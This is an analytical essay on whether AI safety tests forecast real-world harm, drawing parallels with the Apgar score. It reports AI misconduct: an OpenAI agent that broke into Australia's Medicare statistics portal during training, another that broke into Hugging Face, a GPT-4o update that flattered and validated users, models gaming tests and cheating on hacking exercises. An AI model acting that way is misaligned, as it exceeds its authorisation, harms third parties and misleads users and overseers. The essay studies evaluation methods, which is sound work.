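If the true rate were 27%, about 21 of the 77 people with AI would have finished. Only nine people in the whole trial did, so the forecasters clearly overestimated how many would succeed. They may still have been right about how much AI helps compared with the internet. Their predictions imply that AI multiplies the chance of success by 2.25. The measured ratio was 0.79, but its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62, and includes 2.25. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

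Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. The researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The people with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Their clearest advantage was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80% and 63%, with a p-value of 0.025.

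That result would not meet the standard in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which is a p-value below 0.005 for new causal claims. The guidelines also recommend keeping the same model throughout a trial, but Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave participants new models as companies released them. GPT-5 came out after most sessions had ended, so the results mainly describe earlier models.

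Over the eight weeks, the people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource. Watching someone do a delicate job may teach it better than reading instructions, and a benchmark of written questions cannot show this.

Novices gain much more from AI when the work stays on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised their accuracy on a set of biology benchmarks from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose about 3.5-fold. On one benchmark, which required long written answers about viruses, novices with AI did no better than those without it. The two studies used different people and tasks, so they can't be compared exactly,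 but together they suggest that trials in which users only answer questions are not enough to predict a model's effect in a laboratory.

The laboratory trial does not show the limit of what AI can do for an attacker. Success would be harder in real life because attackers would have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which the participants did not have to do. But a determined group could practise for longer than the trial's eight weeks, and it would now have better models. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues warn against using the results to estimate the worst case.

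### Too reassuring in one case, too alarming in the other

In both trials, people got less help from a model than its test scores suggested. In medicine, this made the chatbots look safer than they were, because patients depend on being able to use the model's knowledge. In biology, it made the models look more dangerous than they were, because beginners can't misuse knowledge they are unable to apply. Test scores therefore overstate safety when the help is something people want users to have and overstate danger when it isn't, so a developer can't correct for the gap by assuming that every score makes a model look too safe.

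According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The laboratory trial suggests that a forecast based on those tests would have overestimated how much the models helped novices. The safeguards were still reasonable, since the companies did not yet have the trial's results.

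Trials are too slow to replace the quick tests. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and the paper appeared in February 2026, after companies had released newer models. Researchers could use trials to calibrate the tests by giving different groups models with different scores and checking whether the higher-scoring models helped more. They could not do this with the laboratory trial because participants switched freely between models.

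### A tie on the index and a 17-point gap at work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has compared several models on benchmarks and real work. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI has also given models tasks from its staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and marked the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees.

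*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Kelly Hong, 2026) reports that in November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on these tasks, 17 points less than Claude Fable 5.2. The two models scored about the same on the index, so a buyer who relied on it would have thought them interchangeable. The index also didn't show that both models, though at the top of it, fell short of the employee standard, as did the other four.

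In an earlier round in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65%, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Fable 5.1 on the index at that time, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). In both rounds, OpenAI's model compared better with its rival on the index than on the real tasks. This is weak evidence of a consistent bias, because each pair of models came from the same two companies and the tasks may have been largely the same.

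The October round had only 11 tasks. If the November round had a similar number, two tasks that one model did well and the other failed almost completely could produce a 17-point gap. Epoch's tasks also measure the quality of work at one organisation, not harm. They are still a useful check, because the same staff judged every model on work they know well.

Hong, Burnham and Bye explain why benchmark scores differ from performance at real work. Benchmark designers often choose tasks that are easy to mark, and they set the difficulty to separate new models from older ones, not to compare models with people. Developers sometimes train their models for the benchmark as well. Some benchmarks have also become too easy to show which of the best models is better. OpenAI reported in its announcement *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 98% on the hardest level of the FrontierMath benchmark, 99.9%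 on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench. A later model could hardly score higher on these, even if it were much better at real work.

### The update that flattered its users

Trials and realistic tasks measure outcomes that researchers chose in advance. Some of the best-known failures of AI models were ones nobody had set out to measure before release.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon complained that it praised almost anything they wrote. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company admitted that the new version also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It began withdrawing the update three days after the release.

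OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI trusted the measurements over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

None of the tests that OpenAI required for release measured sycophancy, although such tests existed. Ren and colleagues had used one on a group of chat models the year before. The good scores may have been accurate for what the required tests measured, but they could not predict sycophancy.

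The trial with real users is more worrying because it came closest to real use. People often enjoy flattery, so they may give better ratings to a model that flatters more, and the model with the worst flattery problem can score highest.

The expert testers came nearest to a correct forecast, but that doesn't show that hunches are generally better than measurements. To find out, OpenAI would need to count how often testers felt uneasy about other updates that then caused no trouble. In its account, OpenAI also doesn't say how many users acted on the model's flattery or how many were harmed.

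### An agent in a government website

Early on 19 June 2026, an AI agent at OpenAI was researching medical spending. After trying and failing to get non-public data from an Australian health statistics agency, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these events from emails and messages released by the Australian parliament.

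OpenAI told the Australian authorities that the agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) also reports that the agents did not access anyone's medical records. The direct harm was therefore small, although an agent that can run its own instructions on a government server could do much more harm.

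The breach happened before release, "during internal training and evaluation", according to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Information Age reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. The breach therefore isn't evidence that a release test gave a false forecast about the public product. But it exposes a gap in testing before release, because a model can cause harm while its developer is still training or testing it.

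A hacking test could have shown that the agent was able to break into a website, but not whether it would do so when asked only to research medical spending. Testing for that requires an ordinary task in which the easy method is blocked and only a forbidden one would work. The UK's AI Security Institute came closer to this when it counted how often models cheated on its hacking exercises, but hacking was already their assigned task.

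OpenAI built a more relevant test only after another of its models broke into Hugging Face. The company's announcement of GPT-6 Astra describes a new evaluation, based on that incident, that is meant to check whether a model understands what the user wants and restrains its own behaviour. Such a test can help prevent a repeat, but a model that passes it may still fail in a way that no one has seen yet.

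The Medicare breach also took a long time to come to light, and anyone who had counted incidents in July would have recorded none. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, after searching the records of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September. The agency's security team noticed the email a day and a half later and took several more days to confirm the weakness in its website.

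### Why case reports give no rate

People write case reports because something went wrong, so the reports leave out models that passed a test and then behaved well, as well as models that failed a test and were never released to the public. A bad failure after a good test result therefore doesn't prove that the test can't predict anything.

Suppose a test flags 16 of the 20 cases with a bad outcome and misses the other four. If each miss becomes a news story, readers will see four failures and no successes, although the test caught 80% of the bad cases. A test that flagged nothing would have led to 20 stories. Readers who see only a few stories can't distinguish the two tests unless they also know how many cases each one caught.

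An incident rate based on OpenAI's search of billions of runs would be a poor estimate of the risk to a customer, even though the search seems to supply the missing total. If it had found ten serious incidents in two billion runs, for example, the rate would be one in 200 million. But many training runs probably give the agent no chance to break into anything, and the customer's version has safeguards that the internal agent lacked. A useful rate would count only runs in which the agent had a similar opportunity, and calculating it would also require checking how many incidents the search overlooks.

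The same difficulty applies to the misuse of AI. Bengio and colleagues regard the use of AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images as well documented, but say that systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remains limited. Without such data, researchers can't tell whether models with worse safety scores lead to more fraud.

The number of reported failures also depends on whether developers look for them. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its old records, but a company that never searched would have nothing to report and might appear safer. If regulators or buyers ranked developers by their number of published incidents, developers would have a reason to stop searching.

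## Where the comparison with the Apgar score holds and where it fails

A newborn's Apgar score also depends on who assesses the baby and who records the score. *Selective nonreporting of 5-min Apgar scores* (Grünebaum, Landau and Chervenak, 2025) examined the records of 3.07 million American babies delivered by midwives at term and at a normal weight between 2016 and 2023. In planned home births, 39.2% of the babies got a perfect 10 at five minutes, compared with 1.6% in hospital births. Better health is very unlikely to explain so large a gap, because scores below 4 were also more common in the home births (0.26% against 0.17%).

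Five-minute Apgar scores are missing for 3.1% of the home births and 0.13% of the hospital births. If midwives leave the score blank mostly when a baby is in trouble, home birth looks safer than it is. Grünebaum and colleagues calculate that if half of the missing scores were below 4, the odds of such a score would be 7.7 times as high at home as in hospital. Nobody knows whether the true share is half or almost none. The home births have 7,303 missing scores and only 597 recorded scores below 4, so the comparison depends heavily on what we assume about the missing ones.

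Comparing AI developers by their published test results involves the same uncertainty, because a developer can leave out a test that went badly. To avoid biased scores, Apgar wanted someone other than the person delivering the baby to give the score. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, likewise want outsiders to lead red-team tests, but for a stronger reason. A developer has an incentive not to build the best attack it can, because it might discover that its model is useful to hackers and that it can't prevent this. It would then have to admit to releasing such a model knowingly.

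### Other things the tests have in common

The Apgar score and quick AI safety screens both combine measures of different things into one result. Mense and colleagues compared each Apgar sign at one minute with the number of treatments the baby was receiving at five minutes. The correlations were between 0.44 and 0.52 for heart rate, breathing, reflexes and muscle tone, but only 0.21 for skin colour, which counts for as many points as each of the others. A safety grade that pools 12 hazards has the same weakness.

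A score also means little without a note of what help the baby or model was getting. A chatbot tested behind its company's content filters is like a baby scored on a ventilator. The chatbot's good result may be accurate, but it doesn't apply to a customer who gets the model without the filters.

People have read more into both Apgar scores and AI safety screens than the results show. According to *The Apgar Score and Infant Mortality*, doctors once diagnosed asphyxia from a low score alone. *The Apgar Score*, a statement by American professional bodies, rules out both this and using the score to predict an individual infant's outcome. Red-team results can be interpreted even more loosely. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) points out that the field has no consensus on the tests' scope, structure or assessment criteria. Two companies can therefore both report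 that their models "passed red teaming" after quite different exercises.

### Many births, few models

Researchers can check the Apgar score against later disability because even a small country has tens of thousands of births a year. The newest Danish cohort had more than 800,000 children. Williams and colleagues could compare OpenAI's forecasts with real conversations for only four releases in about eight months.

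Four releases produce a huge number of conversations but only four cases for testing whether models with worse scores do more harm. With four models, the correlation between score and harm must exceed 0.95 to be significant at the usual 5% level, compared with 0.44 for 20 models. Successive models from one company also share much of their design and training, so four of them provide less information than four unrelated models would.

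In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) warned that developers had no track record of forecasting what future models could do, and might not have many generations of models to build one before the models became dangerous. OpenAI has since started a track record of forecasting common misbehaviour in ChatGPT. Building one for catastrophes would take far longer, and hopefully there will never be enough cases to do so.

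Models also change more than babies do. A newborn in 2026 has much the same heart and lungs as one in 1953, although treatment has changed. A chatbot that gains the ability to run programs or send emails can fail in ways that its predecessor could not. Williams and colleagues caution that their results do not show the method would still work after a sudden change of this kind. The Apgar score's record is a reason to take this warning seriously, since Ehrhardt and colleagues found no clear link between the score and later disability when the babies were extremely premature rather than full-term.

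Slow harms are even harder to trace to the model that was screened. A doctor who checks a seven-year-old for cerebral palsy is examining the same child who scored 3 at birth. But if a chatbot encourages a lonely user to withdraw from friends and the user has a breakdown a year later, the company may have replaced the model twice by then, and it would be hard to tell which version was responsible.

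A newborn also cannot recognise the test or train for it, although obstetricians could score the baby generously. AI models often recognise tests, and developers can train them on similar prompts, so a link between score and harm that researchers establish this year may not hold next year. Statisticians call a prediction performative when publishing it changes what it predicts. If a bank announces its rules for scoring loan applicants, for example, some applicants will soon arrange their finances to fit them. The bank then has to keep checking whether high scorers are still more likely to repay. A regulator that published a pass mark for AI models would likewise have to keep checking whether models that pass still cause less harm.

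### Outcomes that nobody gets to see

Treatment changes what happens to a low-scoring baby, but researchers can still follow the child. When a developer withholds a model, researchers cannot observe what harm it would have caused after release. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and it arises whenever a decision hides the outcome. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it with bail. Courts use risk scores to predict whether a defendant will miss the trial or commit another crime. A defendant in jail has little opportunity to do either, so courts cannot learn from the records what the defendant would have done if released.

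Some comparisons are possible despite the missing outcomes. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working for a company that made very small loans and wanted to compare an AI system with its human loan officers. Repayment records showed who was right when the officers had approved a loan that the AI would have refused. When the officers had refused a loan that the AI would have approved, there was no repayment record, so the company could not tell whether the AI was right.

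For AI releases, this means developers can learn whether a stricter pass mark would have kept out models that later did harm, but not whether a looser one would have been safe. Suppose developers released 15 of 20 models, and three of those 15 caused serious trouble. A proposed looser rule would release the same 15 and four of the five that were withheld. Its failure rate could be as low as 3 in 19 (16%), if none of the four extra models caused serious trouble, or as high as 7 in 19 (37%), if all of them did. More data on the 15 released models would not narrow that range.

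D'Amour describes a way to recover some of the missing outcomes by pooling the results of two decision-makers with different standards. If a lenient loan officer approves applicants whom a strict one would refuse, the lender can see how those loans turn out. AI companies' standards differ too, so a lenient company's releases might show what happens to models that a strict one would have held back. But the loan method relies on assigning applicants to officers at random, which has no equivalent for AI models and companies. It also assumes that a decision about one applicant doesn't affect what happens to another. That is doubtful for AI models, because a fraudster who cannot use a withheld model may turn to a rival company's model.

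*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies both problems together. A decision-maker publishes a scoring rule, the population changes in response, and the decision-maker sees outcomes only for cases that scored above the threshold. The paper treats updating the rule from the accepted cases alone as naive. An AI developer does something very similar when it adjusts its release tests using only complaints about released models.

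More often, a developer changes a model that does badly on a screen and then releases it. *Treatment use in prognostic model research*, a review of studies that forecast heart disease, discusses a closer parallel, in which doctors use a forecast to decide whom to treat. If the treatment works, fewer patients fall ill than predicted, so a sound forecast appears to overestimate the risk. If researchers instead build a forecast from treated patients and apply it to untreated ones, it will underestimate their risk.

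Suppose a chatbot would give dangerous medical advice in 40 of every 100,000 replies, and a test measures this correctly. The developer then retrains the chatbot, and the rate in real use is 10 in 100,000. Anyone comparing the two figures will conclude that the test result was four times too high. For a forecast to be useful, forecasters therefore have to state whether it describes the model as tested or as released, and which filters are in place. OpenAI's forecast for harassment by GPT-5.5 applied before other safeguards acted, so the rate in the replies users saw should have been lower even if the forecast was perfect.

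A developer can copy a model and run the old and repaired versions on the same conversations, counting the bad replies from each, whereas a doctor cannot both treat a baby and leave the same baby untreated. The developer could run this comparison even for a model it will never release. That would recover some of the missing outcomes, but only the bad replies and not their effects on people. The simulation would also be less trustworthy for withheld models, because OpenAI has been able to check it only on models it released.

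### One child and ten million replies

The comparison misleads most when the official rule against using the Apgar score to forecast an individual child's outcome is applied to an individual AI model. A child either develops epilepsy or does not, so one child's outcome is weak evidence for or against a forecast of 3.5%. Among 1,000 children with that risk, about 24 to 46 should develop epilepsy, and a doctor who counted 100 cases would know that the forecast was wrong.

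A released model has millions of conversations, and these form a group in the same way as the 1,000 children. If chance were the only source of error, a known rate of bad replies would produce these numbers:

| True rate of a bad reply | Expected in 10 million replies | Usual range |
|---|---|---|
| 10 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 940 to 1,060 |
| 1 in a million | 10 | 4 to 17 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | 0 to 3 |
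| 1 in a billion | 0.01 | 0 |

A developer who forecast a rate of 3 in 100,000 for the common failure in the top row would soon discover the mistake. Forecasting how often a model does something common may therefore be easier than forecasting one child's future, even though medicine has far more experience. Forecasting the single catastrophe in the bottom row is more like forecasting the child's future, because the catastrophe either happens or does not, and a year without it is compatible with almost any forecast.

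Many of a doctor's errors about the 1,000 children cancel out, because each child has a different body and a different birth. But all the conversations go through the same model, so a mistake about the model affects every one of them. OpenAI's forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21, and replaying more conversations in the same faulty simulation would have made the forecast more precise but no more accurate. To learn how large such errors usually are, a developer has to compare forecasts and outcomes for many models. The shortage of models therefore limits even forecasts of common failures, though much less than it limits forecasts of disasters.

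Williams and colleagues suggest that developers can make some failures easier to detect by deliberately sampling more of the conversations in which trouble is likely, then correcting for this in the final estimate. If a failure occurs only in conversations about medication, and these make up 1% of the total, a million of them contain as many chances to see it as 100 million conversations sampled at random. This doesn't help when the failure depends on a new ability that old conversations wouldn't bring out.

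For catastrophes, developers mostly rely on a different kind of argument, that the test covers a step an attacker could not skip. They reason that if a model cannot troubleshoot simple laboratory work, it cannot guide someone through making a virus. This argument can work from a single case, just as a doctor needs no statistics to predict what will happen to a baby who never breathes and gets no help. But Barnett and Thiergart point out that it works only if the dangerous task requires success on the test. They think experts might be able to show this for misuse by people, whose methods experts understand. They see no way yet to show it for an AI system acting alone, which might find a route that does not require the tested skill.

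### Using a screen only to trigger action

Since so many forecasts are hard to check, perhaps people should use a screen only to decide what to do next. There is a good deal to be said for this. Acting on a flag makes sense whenever:

chance that the flag is right > cost of acting ÷ harm that acting would prevent

If a fuller examination costs $1 million and would prevent $200 million of harm when the flag is right, it is worthwhile as long as at least one flag in 200 is right. The developer does not need to know whether 5% or 50% of flags are right. It also does not need years of outcome data, which it will not have for AI, and it avoids publishing a number that a sales department could present as a promise. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a similar role for red-team tests. They think a model can always be misused, so testers should look for early warning of what attackers will soon be able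 to do and use the results to build defences outside the model.

But a trigger also needs supporting evidence. Mense and colleagues wrote in 2025, more than 70 years after Apgar's first paper, that nobody had properly validated either the full score or the three signs in current guidelines as a way to identify babies who need resuscitation. In their own data, heart rate, reflexes and breathing at one minute accounted for 31% of the variation in how many treatments babies were receiving at five minutes. That figure may slightly overstate how well the signs identify babies who need help. The staff who chose the treatments could see the baby, so some of the association may come from staff reacting to the signs.

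The comparison has a larger problem when a screen raises no flag. A baby who scores 9 goes to its mother, and staff can still step in if it turns blue, whereas a model with a clean result may go out to millions of people. Barnett and Thiergart write that a model's success on a dangerous task usually triggers an action, while a failure leads people to assume implicitly that the model is safe to deploy. The argument for using screens only to trigger action is therefore convincing for bad results, when the response takes little effort, but it doesn't justify releasing a model after a good one.

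### The forecast inside every release

Some people conclude the opposite, that developers should forecast more openly. A company that releases a model must expect the harm to be tolerable, or at least worth the benefits. Keeping that expectation private only makes it harder for anyone to find out that it was wrong. Williams and colleagues say that replaying conversations makes evaluation "a checkable forecast". If OpenAI had kept its forecasts for GPT-5.4 private, outsiders would never have learned about the failure on calculator hacking, and OpenAI might have had less reason to look for the cause.

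However, a decision to release a model does not always imply a forecast as definite as this argument needs. A company may release a model because it seems no worse than the last one, or because rivals already offer something similar. Those judgements are forecasts of a sort, but only of differences in harm, so nobody could work out an expected number of harmed users from them. Even a definite forecast need not come from the test. If managers approve a release because access is limited to 50 trusted customers, their confidence does not come from the model's benchmark score.

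Putting a number on the risk of a rare disaster doesn't make the forecast checkable. Suppose a developer puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in 1,000 per release, and a critic puts it at one in 100. The chance of 20 releases without a catastrophe would be 98% by the developer's estimate and 82% by the critic's. Such a record would favour the developer's estimate by a factor of only 1.2, so both could reasonably keep their opinions. A figure like "one in 1,000" can also seem more precise than it is, because it looks as though it came from counting past cases.

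In such cases, publishing the assumptions may be more useful than publishing the number. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to require this, with outside experts reviewing whether the developer has considered every route to harm, whether the test tasks are good substitutes for the dangerous ones, and whether the testers got the model to do its best. A virologist can dispute such an assumption before anything goes wrong. However, Barnett and Thiergart also want development to stop if the assumptions lack adequate justification, and they think many of them cannot currently be justified well. Anyone who accepts both claims is close to calling for a halt to the most advanced work, but a company that rejects the halt could still agree to publish its assumptions.

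Despite these objections, forecasts are still worth stating when outcomes are common enough to count. A company that can measure every week how often its product invents facts has little reason not to predict that rate.

### The same model in different hands

The most radical objection is that no test of a model can forecast harm, because the harm depends on who uses the model and for what. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into opening a harmful link. The email itself may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The page behind the link makes it criminal, and the model writes the email without access to that page. A model that refused to help with phishing would therefore have to refuse to write emails. They make the same point about propaganda, citing research in which true but misleading posts increased reluctance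 to vaccinate 50 times as much as false ones. A model that refused every request for a falsehood could still help a propagandist by accurately summarising news stories, to which the propagandist would later add misleading context.

In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) distinguish first-order effects, such as whether an answer is accurate or offensive, from second-order effects, the longer-term results of people using the system. Benchmarks can measure first-order effects, but to study second-order effects they want researchers to test AI in the field, with the people and organisations that will use it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that safety research should measure how much a model increases a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. A model could score very high on dangerous knowledge yet add almost nothing to that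 ability if its users could have found the same knowledge in a library or could not apply it.

The trials with patients and laboratory beginners support this objection, as does the 14-fold difference in estimated harm to teenagers between two chatbots with the same failure rate. If systems with the same score can cause very different amounts of harm, nobody can calculate the harm from the score.

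Harm after release depends on the setting as well as the model, but a screen can still be useful if its forecast specifies the setting. A child's risk of cerebral palsy after a low Apgar score also depends on the hospital, and it changed when Danish hospitals began to cool newborns with brain injuries, yet the score still separated higher risks from lower ones. OpenAI's simulation specifies the setting by keeping the product and the users nearly the same and changing the model. A forecast such as "in this product, with its present users, false claims about tools will become three times as common" is therefore easier to defend than "this model will harm 500 people".

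Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mainly about misuse, and they say its argument applies less strongly to accidents and to biased or toxic output. They accept that some content, such as sexual images of children, is harmful whatever anyone does with it, and that studying models makes sense when the concern is that people will rely on bad legal or medical advice. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that it sometimes makes sense to intervene at the level of the model and sometimes at the level of the system or its setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Cullen's position fits the evidence better than the title of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay does.

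The exceptions have probably become more important since 2024. No criminal user directed the agent that broke into the Medicare portal, so a test would not have had to account for a user's intentions. The agent's setting still mattered, but a developer knows the setting in which its own agents work. When more of the harm comes from what a model does by itself, testing it in a realistic setting can reveal more of the risk.

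### What a test was designed for

Critics of both kinds of test often say that nobody designed them to predict. The Apgar score's original purpose is disputed, and *The Apgar score and race* adds the possibility that Apgar wanted to make doctors pay attention to newborns. At the time, the obstetrician was busy delivering the placenta, the anaesthetist was looking after the mother, and the paediatrician was often elsewhere.

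As Kane argued about exams, each use of a score needs its own evidence. The inventor's intentions don't show whether a use works. If only the original purpose were legitimate, people would have to settle what that purpose was before using the score for anything, and the answer might rule out using it to trigger treatment as well as to predict disability.

Designing a tool to predict an outcome does not guarantee that its predictions are accurate. *External validation of QUiPP App in three independent European cohorts* (Fischer, Bos and colleagues, 2025) tested an app that was built from British data to forecast premature birth. The test covered 1,432 women with symptoms in other European countries. When a woman who gave birth within a week was compared with one who did not, the app gave the first woman the higher risk between 74% and 84% of the time. But it generally underestimated the chance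 of premature birth among women at greater risk, so a doctor who trusted its percentages would have wrongly reassured some of them.

The same reasoning applies to red-team tests. Majumdar and colleagues trace them to Prussian war games of the early 19th century and complain that companies have narrowed an exercise in challenging plans into a search for flaws in finished models. They may be right that this wastes much of the method's value, but the narrower tests might still predict harm. Finding out requires comparing test results with what happens after release.

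A test that was "never designed to predict" has therefore probably not been validated as a forecast, but validation could still show that it works as one. There is reason to expect a poor forecast, because designers choose different material for different jobs. Apgar picked signs that staff could see within seconds, not signs that she knew to be linked with disability at age seven. OpenAI chose its difficult prompts to find faults rather than to resemble ordinary use. That was a good reason to suspect that the prompts would forecast badly, but only the comparison with real conversations showed that they did.
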